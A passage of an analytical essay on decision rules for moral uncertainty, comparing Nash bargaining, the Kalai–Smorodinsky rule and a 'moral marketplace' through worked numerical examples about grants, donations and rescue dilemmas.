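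Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate that caution with two acts and two equally likely states of the world. One act is worth (2, 1) in the first state and (1, 2) in the second, and the other is worth (2, 1) in both. With equal credences MEC scores both acts at 1.5. The Nash rule prefers the first, whose expected values of 1.5 and 1.5 give a weighted product of 1.5, against about 1.41 for the second. (The 2019 paper prints 0.58 and 0.5, but its ranking is right.)

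One defence of the coin flip is that if thousands of donors with James's credences each flip a weighted coin, their total donations will almost certainly divide 60–40 anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between donors. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, is not sure he finds the coin flip implausible. If further pounds do less good on either theory, the split is better than the coin flip rather than tied with it.

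### Where the gains start

The disagreement point has mattered little so far, but it determines the outcome in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of a grant-maker called Abdullah. He has four applications to consider and is torn between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient species and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
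|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, because both theories rank other applications at least as high and the all-species theory ranks all of them far higher. The Pareto frontier runs from the cash transfers through the eradication programme to the leaflets. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not work out which grant the rule selects. With 50% credence in each theory, the answers are these:

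| Disagreement point | Its value | Abdullah funds | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst results on the frontier | (10, 0) | Eradication | (15, 9) |
| Worst results among all options | (−50, 0) | Cash transfers | (10, 10) |
| Random dictator | (15, 5) | Eradication with probability 7/9, leaflets with probability 2/9 | about (16.1, 7.0) |
| No grant, if worth 0 on both scales | (0, 0) | Eradication | (15, 9) |

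Measured from (10, 0), the cash transfers give the all-species subagent nothing and the leaflets give the humans-only subagent nothing, so both have a product of zero. Eradication brings gains of 5 and 9. (From the same point, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a mixture of eradication and leaflets worth about (16.4, 6.4).)

If the starting point is (−50, 0), the all-species subagent gains at least 60 from any application Abdullah would seriously consider. Choosing eradication over the cash transfers raises its gain from 60 to 65, or 8%, and cuts the humans-only subagent's gain by 10%. The product of the two gains falls from 600 to 585, so Abdullah makes the cash transfers.

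The random dictator point is a coin toss between the leaflets and the cash transfers, each theory's favourite. It gives the all-species subagent 15, the same as eradication would, so eradication alone gains that subagent nothing. The humans-only subagent can accept some chance of the leaflets and still gain, and the Nash product is largest when that chance is two in nine.

Including the rat experiments should not change the decision, but under the rule's second version it moves the grant from eradication to cash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer taking the worst results from the frontier alone. They point out that MEC has the same problem and remedy when it equalises the spread of each theory's scores. If Abdullah follows MEC and rescales both theories so that the gap between best and worst is 1, he funds eradication when he ignores the rat experiments and the cash transfers when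 he includes them.

Under their remedy, Abdullah's decision can still depend on frontier options he would never choose. Suppose the leafleting group withdraws. The frontier now runs only from cash transfers to eradication, and its worst results are (10, 9). With two options left and equal credences, the rule selects a coin toss between them instead of a definite grant to eradication. Nash's independence axiom does not prevent this, because it applies only when the disagreement point stays fixed.

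Using "do nothing" as the disagreement point avoids these shifts, since new applications do not change what happens if Abdullah makes no grant. But doing nothing is often the best option according to one of the theories. If an agent can kill one person to save two, a subagent whose theory forbids killing already gets its best result when the agent does nothing. It will not agree to anything else, even if the agent has only 1% credence in its theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention using the option that is best on non-moral grounds as the disagreement point. For Alice that may be the dinner, and then the lenient subagent can refuse every donation.

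No actual breakdown in bargaining fixes the disagreement point, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing whichever point makes the rule's verdicts satisfactory. In her slides, Greaves adopts the random dictator point. Kaczmarek and colleagues object that this leaves the point a free variable, constrained only by the plausibility of the verdicts. The objection matters most where intuitions are weak, as in Abdullah's case, because an agent who needs the rule to decide what to do has no verdicts of her own to test the disagreement point against.

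Lloyd also argues that the random dictator and anti-utopia points penalise risk-averse theories. His example is a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. If both theories value money linearly, starting from either point gives global health 60% of the donation. Suppose instead that the global health theory is risk-averse and values its share of the donation at the square root of that share. Its subagent then values a 60% chance of the whole sum the same as a certain 36%, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The subagent will therefore settle for less, and global health gets about 50% of the money from the random dictator point and about 43% from the anti-utopia point.

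Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share. A defender could reply that the square root may reflect diminishing returns, in which case the first pounds matter more and MEC would also give global health less than 60% (56% if the scales are comparable). Lloyd answers that numbers derived from choices between lotteries need not measure how much good the money does. The defender's reply therefore works only for theories whose numbers do measure this, and the formula treats both kinds of theory the same.

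### When one percent wins

Under MEC, Heiyau devoted almost everything to insects because of a tiny chance that they are sentient. The weighted Nash rule avoids this because it is scale-invariant, so the choice stays the same even if all the insect subagent's utilities are multiplied by a trillion. If Heiyau has 1% credence in the theory that favours insects, there are only two options, and the disagreement point is anti-utopia, she gives insects a 1% chance of receiving her money.

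A badly placed disagreement point can still let the 1% theory win. Let A be the ordinary charities, which theory 1 favours, and B the insect project, which theory 2 favours. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the rule selects B outright if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) / (u₁(B) − d₁)] × [(u₂(B) − d₂) / (u₂(B) − u₂(A))].

The first fraction compares what subagent 1 loses by accepting B instead of A with what it gains from B over disagreement. If disagreement would be catastrophic for subagent 1, that fraction is tiny, and subagent 1 will accept almost anything. The second fraction equals 1 if disagreement is exactly as bad for subagent 2 as A is.

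With credences of 99% and 1%, the left side is 1/99, or about 0.0101. Let A be worth (1, 0) and B be worth (0, 1), and keep d₂ at 0. The chances then depend on d₁ as follows:

| Value of disagreement to subagent 1 | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| −10 | 89% | 11% |
| −50 | 49% | 51% |
| −100 | 0% | 100% |

Heiyau could easily reach the last row. Suppose that she could also burn down a hospital, which is worth −100 on the ordinary theory and 0 on the insect theory. She would never do it, but if she uses the worst results among all her options as the disagreement point, merely having that option makes her give everything to insects. If she uses the worst results on the frontier instead, she returns to the first row.

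A favorable disagreement point can also give the 1% theory more influence. If disagreement gives the insect subagent half of its best possible gain, the rule excludes every option that gives it less, however low Heiyau's credence in its theory is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the rule resists fanaticism somewhat better than MEC but is not immune to it. They leave open whether real cases meet their condition.

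*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proposes limiting fanaticism in other ways, by replacing MEC with a credence-weighted trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme evaluations of an option, or with a credence-weighted median. If one theory's evaluation is already an outlier, making it a million times more extreme does not change the median. But the agent can take a median across theories only if she can compare their scores, which the Nash rule does not require.

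The feature that protects Heiyau from insects also makes the rule insensitive to stakes that many people think should count. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who only slightly prefers the taste of meat, and who has 60% credence that eating it is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism. Refraining seems sensible, but under the rule this person should eat meat with 60% probability.

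The open problems at the end of Greaves's slides include a related difficulty. If the agent has any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good, that theory's subagent never gains anything, so every product is zero and the rule gives almost no guidance. The agent could leave out such a theory. But if the theory implied even a minute difference in value between her options, scale invariance would give its subagent the full bargaining power that her credence allows, so an arbitrarily small change in the theory could greatly change her decision.

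### Jenny's two choices

The rule can respond to stakes when an agent decides several matters at once, because it can compare how much is at stake in each matter according to the same theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in each of two theories, total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Each pair of numbers gives the value on the utilitarian scale and then on the common-sense scale.

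| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reducing extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Give to local homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

On the utilitarian scale, killing is better than letting die by 1 point, and reducing extinction risk is better than helping the homeless by 19. On the common-sense scale, letting die is better by 19 points and helping the homeless is better by 1.

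If Jenny treats the two matters separately, each is a choice between two options that the theories rank in opposite order, so under the rule she tosses a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and their average is (0, 0). She has a one-in-four chance of killing the one and supporting the homeless, which is dreadful on both theories.

If she treats both matters as a single choice among four plans, the subagents can trade: the utilitarian subagent gives up 1 point on killing, and the common-sense subagent gives up 1 point on the donation. Letting the two die and reducing extinction risk is then worth (9, 9), a gain of 19 for each subagent over the frontier's worst results, (−10, −10). The rule selects this plan for any credence in utilitarianism between 5% and 95%. If gains are measured from the random dictator point instead, the rule selects the same plan at equal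 credences.

(Ecoffet and Lehman report a similar effect under a different rule, Nash voting, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020): their learning agent ignores stakes in one trolley problem but becomes somewhat sensitive to them when it faces two in the same episode.)

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the gap between the two results the problem of small worlds. A small-world model treats decisions one at a time, and a grand-world model treats many decisions as one choice between plans. The grandest model would cover everything Jenny will ever do, which is far too much for her to work out. She has to use a smaller model, but there are many ways to divide up her decisions, and the rule's result depends on which one she uses. MEC avoids this problem if the exchange rate between theories is fixed and the two matters are independent under each theory. If Jenny can compare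 the scales in the table as they stand, killing gains 1 point and loses 19, whether or not she considers the donation at the same time.

### Plans the agent can decide on

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that one way of dividing up decisions is not arbitrary. A rule for moral uncertainty is meant to guide someone deciding what to do, so her options should be the plans she can decide on at that moment. They call this decisionism. Jenny can easily keep four combinations in mind and settle on one, so she should bargain over both matters together and choose the plan worth (9, 9). Almost nobody can settle on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so decisionism does not require the impractical grand-world model.

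This handles Jenny's case as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe it, but the answer depends on when she learns of each choice. If she hears about the $1 million only after the first emergency is over, she could not have included it in her plan. Under decisionism, she then faces two small-world bargains and two coin tosses, even though the stakes and her moral views are the same as before.

An AI system that can plan far ahead raises a further difficulty. Suppose such a system has Jenny's credences, faces her two choices, and also expects to decide years from now whether to break a treaty that protects prisoners. Breaking the treaty is better by 1 point on the utilitarian scale and worse by 400 on the common-sense scale. The system can commit today to a plan for all three decisions, so under decisionism it should bargain over all three.

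Under the best plans the system keeps the treaty and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. The question is what to do about the killing. Measured from each subagent's worst result on the frontier, the gains are:

| Plan for the first choice | Utilitarian gain | Common-sense gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let two die | 19 | 419 | 7,961 |
| Kill one | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |

The system should kill the one, although Jenny, who has the same credences and faces two of the same choices, should let the two die. Killing adds 5.3% to the utilitarian gain and takes only 4.5% from the common-sense gain, because the treaty has already made the common-sense gain very large. Using the random dictator point as the disagreement point gives the same verdict. Under MEC with comparable scales, the treaty would have no effect on the first choice.

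The decision also depends on the system's forecasts. Under the rule, the system should let the two die if it thinks the treaty decision is less than about 85% likely to arise, kill the one if it thinks the chance is above about 95%, and choose by lottery in between. If overseers saw the system kill someone today, they could not tell whether it had applied the rule correctly without checking its estimate of an event years away.

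Both subagents accept this plan as a whole, and a longer horizon does reveal more trades, as a supporter of bargaining could point out. But the common-sense subagent does not need to concede the killing to save the treaty, since the rule would keep the treaty either way. The concession comes from the formula, which requires a subagent to concede more when it has gained more. Decisionism gives a reason for using one model over another, but it also makes the right answer to a question about killing depend on how far ahead the agent can plan.

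### From "inferior" to an open question

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the bargaining rule was inferior to at least one version of MEC, the one that equalises the spread of the theories' scores. They counted small worlds and the treatment of coin flips against bargaining, and thought the best reason to disagree with them was its resistance to fanaticism. In the 2024 journal version, they call it an open question which of the two is better.

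The softer verdict seems right about small worlds, because rescaled MEC can have the same problem, as Kaczmarek and colleagues note in passing. If Jenny rescales the theories separately for each choice, every gap becomes 1 and MEC ties on both the killing and the donation. She can avoid the ties by measuring the spread once over all possible options, but then she has to decide how to weight those options.

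Unlike rescaling, bargaining also guarantees that no party ends up worse off than it would without a compromise. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) favours bargaining over equalising the variance of scores for this reason. It concerns agents who are too far apart to communicate but may still cooperate, because each takes its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Rescaling can leave subagents worse off too. If an agent has 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another, and must choose between two options on which they disagree, rescaled MEC always follows the 51% theory. The random dictator point would have given the other theory a 49% chance of getting its preferred option.

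Distant agents have a reason to reject a compromise that leaves them worse off, since they can go on acting alone. A subagent can't act alone, so the guarantee that it will do no worse than at the disagreement point matters only if its theory has a claim to what that point gives it. Kaczmarek and colleagues try to establish that claim by giving each theory a share of the agent's resources in proportion to her credence in it.

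## Kalai–Smorodinsky in place of Nash

An agent can accept bargaining between theories without accepting Nash's formula. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead gives every subagent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it a notable alternative but leave it outside the scope of their paper. The rule's best-known defenders are economists and computer scientists who apply it to people, groups or engineering goals, so using it for moral uncertainty requires adapting their arguments.

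### Options nobody chooses

Suppose that James is dividing a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare, and has equal credence in his two theories. Each pound does as much good as the last, and without a deal the money is wasted. Both rules split the budget evenly. James then learns that the animal charity can use at most half of it. The even split is still available, so Nash's rule keeps it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives two thirds to poverty and one third to animals, because the animal subagent's largest possible gain has halved and this split gives each subagent two thirds of its largest possible gain.

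Driesen's (2016) *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* defends this shift for two people with the same figures. It uses Luce and Raiffa's idea of levels of aspiration to argue that someone whose best prospect falls while the other person's stays the same will plausibly settle for less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this argument has roughly as much merit for theories as for people. That seems generous, because an imagined subagent has no aspirations unless James gives it some.

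A better argument is that fairness requires every theory to give up the same share of what the agent could have done for it. The even split then becomes unfair once James learns of the limit, because the animal theory gets its best possible result while the poverty theory gets half of its own. The reply is that each pound still does as much for animals as before and the even split already respects the limit, so the limit gives James no reason to take money away from animals.

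The monotonicity axiom of Kalai and Smorodinsky also concerns options that become available. Abdullah's grant applications had these values, with the all-species theory first: cash transfers (10, 10), leaflets (20, 0), disease eradication (15, 9) and rat experiments (−50, 0). Suppose the disagreement point is (10, 0) and a livestock vaccine worth (20, 7) is added. For any given value to the all-species theory, Abdullah can now do at least as well by the humans-only theory as before. But Nash's rule switches from eradication to the vaccine, which lowers the humans-only value from 9 to 7. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the humans-only value rises from 6.4 to 7.9.

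*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) defends monotonicity for predictive models that serve several groups. Under Nash's rule, a more flexible model can serve one group worse, and the people in that group could reasonably complain. It is less clear who could complain about Abdullah's vaccine. If the two scales are comparable, MEC also picks the vaccine, because a gain of 5 on one theory outweighs a loss of 2 on the other. An agent who finds that reasonable has little reason to insist on monotonicity.

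All these contrasts depend on a fixed disagreement point. If James measures each theory's gains from its worst result on the frontier, the limit on the animal charity raises the poverty theory's worst result from nothing to half the budget. Both rules then give poverty three quarters of the budget.

### Abdullah's grants again

With equal credences, the two rules give these answers for Abdullah's original four applications:

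| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Value of the Kalai–Smorodinsky result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst results on the frontier, (10, 0) | Eradication | Eradication 71%, leaflets 29% | (16.4, 6.4) |
| Worst results among all options, (−50, 0) | Cash transfers | Eradication 83%, cash transfers 17% | (14.2, 9.2) |
| Random dictator, (15, 5) | Eradication 78%, leaflets 22% | Eradication 78%, leaflets 22% | (16.1, 7.0) |
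| No grant, (0, 0) | Eradication | Eradication 87%, leaflets 13% | (15.7, 7.8) |

For the top row, each subagent can gain at most 10 from (10, 0). Eradication gives them gains of 5 and 9, so the rule mixes in leaflets until both gain about 6.4.

Moving the disagreement point to (−50, 0) reduces the probability of eradication to zero under Nash's rule. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same move makes eradication slightly more likely and shifts the remaining probability from leaflets to cash. The comparison is less one-sided when measured in value. The all-species theory loses 5 under Nash's rule and 2.3 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, but the humans-only theory gains 1 under Nash's rule and 2.7 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

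If Abdullah refuses to use lotteries, he can choose the application whose smaller fraction is largest. Under this rule he picks eradication from either starting point, whereas under Nash's rule he still switches to cash when the starting point changes.

The rat experiments also affect the outcome under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but gradually. Under Nash's rule, cash completely replaces eradication once the experiments are worth −40 or less to the all-species theory. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, eradication still has a 50% chance when they are worth −130 and a 10% chance at −930.

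A weakness of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that it nearly always produces a lottery. It selects a single good compromise only when that compromise happens to give both subagents equal fractions, whereas Nash's rule often selects one.

### The smallest rescaled score

Measured from the anti-utopia point, a subagent's fraction is

(uᵢ − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ).

The agent rescales each theory's scores so that the theory's worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. One version of MEC maximises the credence-weighted average of these scores. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead makes the smallest of them as large as possible.

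The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore has the same problems as scaling theories by their range. Including the rat experiments widens the all-species theory's range from 10 points to 70. Every serious application then scores above 0.85 on that theory, so the humans-only theory mostly determines the choice. As under Nash's rule, a theory on which the options barely differ counts as much as one on which an option is a catastrophe.

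Jenny's choice between killing one person and letting two die depends on how far ahead she plans, as it does under Nash's rule. If she bargains over that choice and her donation together, she lets the two die, which gives each subagent 95% of its largest possible gain. If she also expects to decide whether to break the treaty protecting prisoners, she kills the one, which gives both subagents 95.2%. Letting the two die would then give the utilitarian subagent only 90.5%.

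*Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2011) supports Kalai–Smorodinsky by proving that it is the only scale-invariant rule for two parties that guarantees minimal equity. Minimal equity requires that no party get less than the smaller of the amounts it would get under two other rules, one that equalises the parties' gains over disagreement and one that equalises their losses from their best outcomes. When Alice divided her £20, both of these rules had her give £12.36 to buy nets. Nash's rule had her give £13.33, which violated minimal equity because it left the lenient subagent with less than it got under either of the other two.

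This may be the best reason to use the rule for moral uncertainty. An agent may suspect that two theories are comparable but not know the exchange rate between them. Because the rule is scale-invariant, the guarantee holds whatever the rate is.

### Adding credences

Kalai and Smorodinsky's original rule doesn't depend on credences. If Heiyau has 1% credence in the theory that favours insects and must choose between two options, measuring gains from the anti-utopia point gives insects a 50% chance. Filling a parliament with delegates in proportion to credence doesn't change this, because the rule gives each delegate the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, even when one theory has ninety-nine delegates and the other has one.

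Dubra (2003), in *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, gives the parties weights. Dubra replaces symmetry with a restricted form of Nash's independence axiom: the settlement survives the loss of unchosen options if the parties' best possible gains shrink in the same proportion. With credences as the weights, the rule for two theories selects the frontier point where

(u₁ − d₁) / [p₁(b₁ − d₁)] = (u₂ − d₂) / [p₂(b₂ − d₂)].

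Heiyau now gives insects a 1% chance, the same as under the weighted Nash rule. But credence weights bring back the problem of counting theories. Sophie, who has 60% credence in utilitarianism, would with 60% probability kill one person to save ten. If she splits her utilitarianism into two doctrines that agree on the value of each option, with 30% credence in each, the weights become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The probability of killing falls to 3/7, or 43%, although her moral views have hardly changed.

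The weights can also steer the rule away from a good compromise. Suppose the options are worth (1, 0), (0.99, 0.99) and (0, 1), the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the agent has 90% credence in the first theory. The weighted Nash rule selects the compromise, as does MEC if the scales are comparable. The weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires gains in the ratio nine to one, so it gives the compromise only an 11% chance and the first theory's top option the rest. Compared with choosing the compromise for certain, the first theory gains less than 0.01 and the second loses 0.88.

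An agent can avoid both results by leaving the rule unweighted and starting from the random dictator point, which already reflects her credences. Splitting a theory into copies then changes nothing, and the compromise gets a 93% chance. Starting there may also remove much of the disagreement with Nash, since the two rules give the same result from that point in Abdullah's case.

### Three or more theories

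With three theories, the rule can waste value. Suppose two of Alice's theories each favour a different charity, and a third cares only that she gives her money away. Giving to the first charity is worth (1, 0, 1), giving to the second is worth (0, 1, 1), and keeping the money is worth (0, 0, 0). If parties can discard utility, as economists usually assume, the rule follows the line from (0, 0, 0) towards (1, 1, 1) and stops at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because the first two theories cannot both get more than half. But splitting the money evenly is worth (0.5, 0.5, 1), which is better for the third theory and no worse for the others.

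Alvin Roth showed in 1979 that no rule for more than two parties satisfies all four of Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, repairs the rule by making the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Alice then gets (0.5, 0.5, 1). Imai proves that this is the only rule that satisfies a revised list of axioms. The revision narrows monotonicity to protect a party only when the new options don't change what the other parties could achieve among themselves. It also adds an independence axiom that applies only when every party's best possible outcome stays the same.

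Driesen extends Dubra's weights to this many-party version, but the agent still has to decide how to count theories. The equity guarantee holds only for two parties, since Rachmilevitch proves that no scale-invariant rule can provide it for more. As under Nash's rule, the agent also has to leave out any theory on which all options are equally good.

### Uses in engineering and machine learning

Engineers often have many goals and no agreed rate for trading one against another. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) treats each goal as a player. Bayesian optimisation searches for good designs when each test takes a lot of time or money, using a statistical model of the earlier tests to choose the next one. The paper's algorithm uses this method to look for the Kalai–Smorodinsky point directly, without mapping the whole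 frontier.

In one experiment they tuned a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with eight objectives covering accuracy, error, training time and prediction time. Of the 150 networks they tested, 94 were on the frontier of those tested, so limiting the choice to the frontier would have ruled out only 56. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice trained and ran faster than the alternative they compared it with, but was slightly less accurate.

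That alternative replaces each objective's values with ranks. Binois and colleagues introduced it because the ordinary rule's choice stays the same when a scale is multiplied by a constant but can change when the scale's logarithm is taken. Ranks would also suit moral theories that only order options. Eradication comes second on both of Abdullah's theories, so with ranks he would fund it. But ranks depend on how many similar options there are. If five more leafleting groups applied, all slightly less effective than the original one but better than eradication on the all-species theory, eradication would fall to seventh place on that theory and the rule would fund the original leaflets.

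The method assumes that all objectives matter equally. A user who wants to favour some of them can set minimum standards, which then serve as the disagreement point. Binois and colleagues set such limits for five of the nine outputs to be matched in a simulation of a building's occupants. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (Binois, Habbal and Picheny, 2021) discusses another way to choose the disagreement point. Each objective is assigned to a player, who controls some of the design variables and optimizes only that objective. The outcome of this uncoordinated play becomes the disagreement point. This makes the point less arbitrary only if there is a good reason for dividing the variables in a particular way.

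Some applications have a natural disagreement point. Han and colleagues predict workers' incomes, and their disagreement point is a model that predicts the average income for everyone. In data from North Dakota, age is about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. A standard method that minimises the largest shortfall from each group's best model achieves 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but its predictions for white workers are worse than the average. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule achieves 57% of the possible improvement for each group. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) includes the same rule in a framework for decisions such as lending, where the parties are a bank, an applicant and a regulator.

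### When agents hold different norms

Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky are both defensible, so different developers might build different rules into their systems. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) studies what happens when learning agents with different ideas of a fair outcome meet. It lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule among possible norms, but its experiments compare maximising total reward with maximising total reward minus a penalty for inequality.

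In one of their games, two players get nothing unless they choose the same action. One action gives the larger total, and the other is better for whichever player gets less. Choosing between the actions by a shared coin toss maximises the Nash product, so three reasonable norms lead to three different choices. Agents trained separately with the same norm did slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair, and agents with different norms did much worse. In a second game, played with coins on a grid, some agents mistook the other player's norm for cheating and punished it.

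Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable norms. Before punishing, the agent checks whether its partner is following a different norm, and if so it picks again from its own set. In the first game, cooperation failed only when the two sets had no norm in common. But flexible agents can be exploited, because an agent that accepts either norm follows the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else.

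An agent's own subagents cannot fail in this way, because the agent chooses one rule for all of them. Two AI systems that each resolve their moral uncertainty sensibly could still fail to agree with each other, and they would then actually get the disagreement point.

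## The moral marketplace

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules leave the agent to choose a disagreement point, and Abdullah's grant often depended on his choice. The moral marketplace derives the disagreement point from ownership. If an agent has 30% credence in a theory, the theory's subagent owns 30% of the agent's resources and may spend them as the theory recommends. Subagents can also trade, but each accepts a deal only if it does better than it would by spending its share alone. Without a deal, every subagent spends its own share, so the disagreement point is the proportional split.

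Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, sketched the idea by analogy with everyday haggling. Lloyd independently built an economic model in which moral theories own property and sign contracts. The two then worked with Patrick Kaczmarek to combine ownership with Nash's formula. If a deal is possible, the agent chooses the one with the largest product of gains over the proportional split. The gains have no exponents because credence already determines the split.

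### A divided donation

Jane is giving away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens in her town. On each theory, a dollar spent on the cause it favours is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar spent on the other. If d% of the money goes to deworming, the result is worth 100 + 4d on the deworming theory and 500 − 4d on the soup kitchen theory.

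Under MEC, if the scales are comparable, the expected choiceworthiness is

0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d,

so Jane gives everything to deworming. In the marketplace, moving a dollar in either direction helps one theory and harms the other. The subagents have nothing to trade, and Jane splits the money 60–40. Kaczmarek and colleagues find this the intuitive answer. They call the principle behind it Proportionality: x% credence in a theory entitles it to x% of the agent's resources.

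The weighted Nash rule can also produce a 60–40 split, but it ranks a weighted coin flip for the whole sum just as high. In the marketplace, neither subagent gains by trading its share for a chance at the whole sum, so they keep the split. Lloyd's risk-averse global health theory, which lost part of its share under the weighted Nash rule, keeps the full 60% it owns here, because any other division would leave one side worse off.

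### A deal between opposites

In another case Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong even if they will be happy. She can fund a fertility initiative, a contraception initiative or malaria nets. With f, c and m as the fractions she gives to each, Kaczmarek and colleagues set the values at

total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
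anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m.

Each subagent prefers to fund its own initiative, where its money is worth 10 instead of 3, whatever the other does. If they act alone, they spend half the fortune on each initiative, the effects cancel, and both get 0. The product of their gains simplifies to 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to nets, and each theory then gets 3.

Kaczmarek and colleagues work out only the case of equal credences. With unequal ones, the same formula gives these results:

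| Credence in total utilitarianism | Without a deal | Value to each theory | With a deal | Value to each theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fertility 50%, contraception 50% | (0, 0) | Nets 100% | (3, 3) |
| 60% | Fertility 60%, contraception 40% | (2, −2) | Fertility 12%, nets 88% | (3.8, 1.4) |
| 80% | Fertility 80%, contraception 20% | (6, −6) | Fertility 56%, nets 44% | (6.9, −4.3) |

Plant suggests that a subagent with £1,000 might refuse to compromise with an opponent that has only £1, and that the two would then act separately. That is right if the deal is all-or-nothing. But in this example, both gain if each moves £1 from the initiatives that cancel each other out to the nets, so they can make some deal at any credence short of certainty.

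Lloyd uses a different formula, called Position Maximin, because Nash's excludes theories that don't average over gambles. The agent lists every efficient deal that leaves no subagent worse off than the split. A deal's score for a subagent is the fraction of listed deals that the subagent doesn't prefer to it. The agent chooses the deal whose lowest score is highest. At 60% credence, this puts about 15% into fertility instead of 12%. The formula needs only each subagent's ranking of the deals, but the fractions depend on how the agent measures the list, so Lloyd has to assume that every resource has a natural unit, such as hours rather than hours squared.

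### What a theory can own

Lloyd's argument for ownership starts from scarcity. Societies never have enough to satisfy everyone's wants, and one good response is to give each person a fair share and let them trade. Moral uncertainty is partly a problem of scarcity too. With unlimited money, Jane could fund both charities, and a surgeon with enough spare organs would face no dilemma about killing one patient to save five others. This argument provides a rationale for the disagreement point, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose theirs by its results.

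The marketplace analogy requires a list of the resources that subagents can own. Lloyd includes working hours as well as wealth, so a subagent that wants climate research can buy hours from one that wants donations to global health. Lloyd also subtracts the money the agent will need to live on from the agent's wealth, which means that most young people's theories start in debt. Without this subtraction, a very demanding theory with 10% credence could give away a tenth of the agent's rent money.

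The mine rescue in Kaczmarek and colleagues' paper shows how much can depend on the list. Ten giraffes are trapped in one shaft and twenty canaries in another, and the water is rising. The agent can block either shaft, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others, or leave both open, in which case some of each will live. If she divides her bricks between the shafts, debris kills them all. She is torn between the views of two philosophers: Peter Singer, who gives all animals with moral standing equal status, and Shelly Kagan, who ranks canaries lower. In this example, a canary's life has a quarter of the value of a giraffe's on Kagan's view.

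| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence would give the worst result on both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore treat the case as a choice among four indivisible options. Each subagent owns a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in that subagent's theory, and the winner makes the decision. With equal credences and no deal, a coin toss between the two shafts is worth (15, 7.5). If both subagents promise to block neither shaft whoever wins, they get (16, 8). This deal is better for both and has the largest Nash product.

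(The paper has 6 giraffes and 12 canaries surviving if both shafts stay open, which should make the values 18 and 9. The deal is the same, but MEC's answer is not. With 16 and 8 it blocks the canaries' shaft, by 12.5 to 12, and with 18 and 9 it blocks neither.)

Even if the subagents owned bricks, the agent would not have to divide them between the shafts, since the subagents could bargain to avoid that disaster. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product of their gains is 128 for blocking neither shaft and 100 for blocking either one. At equal credences, then, the agent blocks neither shaft whether the subagents own bricks or tickets. Now suppose the agent has 90% credence in Singer's view. If the subagents own tickets, they agree to block the canaries' shaft with a probability of about 79% and otherwise block neither. If they own bricks, Kagan's subagent can still ruin the rescue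 with its tenth of the bricks, so the disagreement point stays at (0, 0) and the agent blocks neither shaft.

Ownership therefore determines the disagreement point when an agent divides money between causes that don't interfere with each other. In other cases, the disagreement point depends on what counts as a resource. If the resource is lottery tickets, it is the random dictator point, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already proposed.

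### Lottery tickets and the trolley

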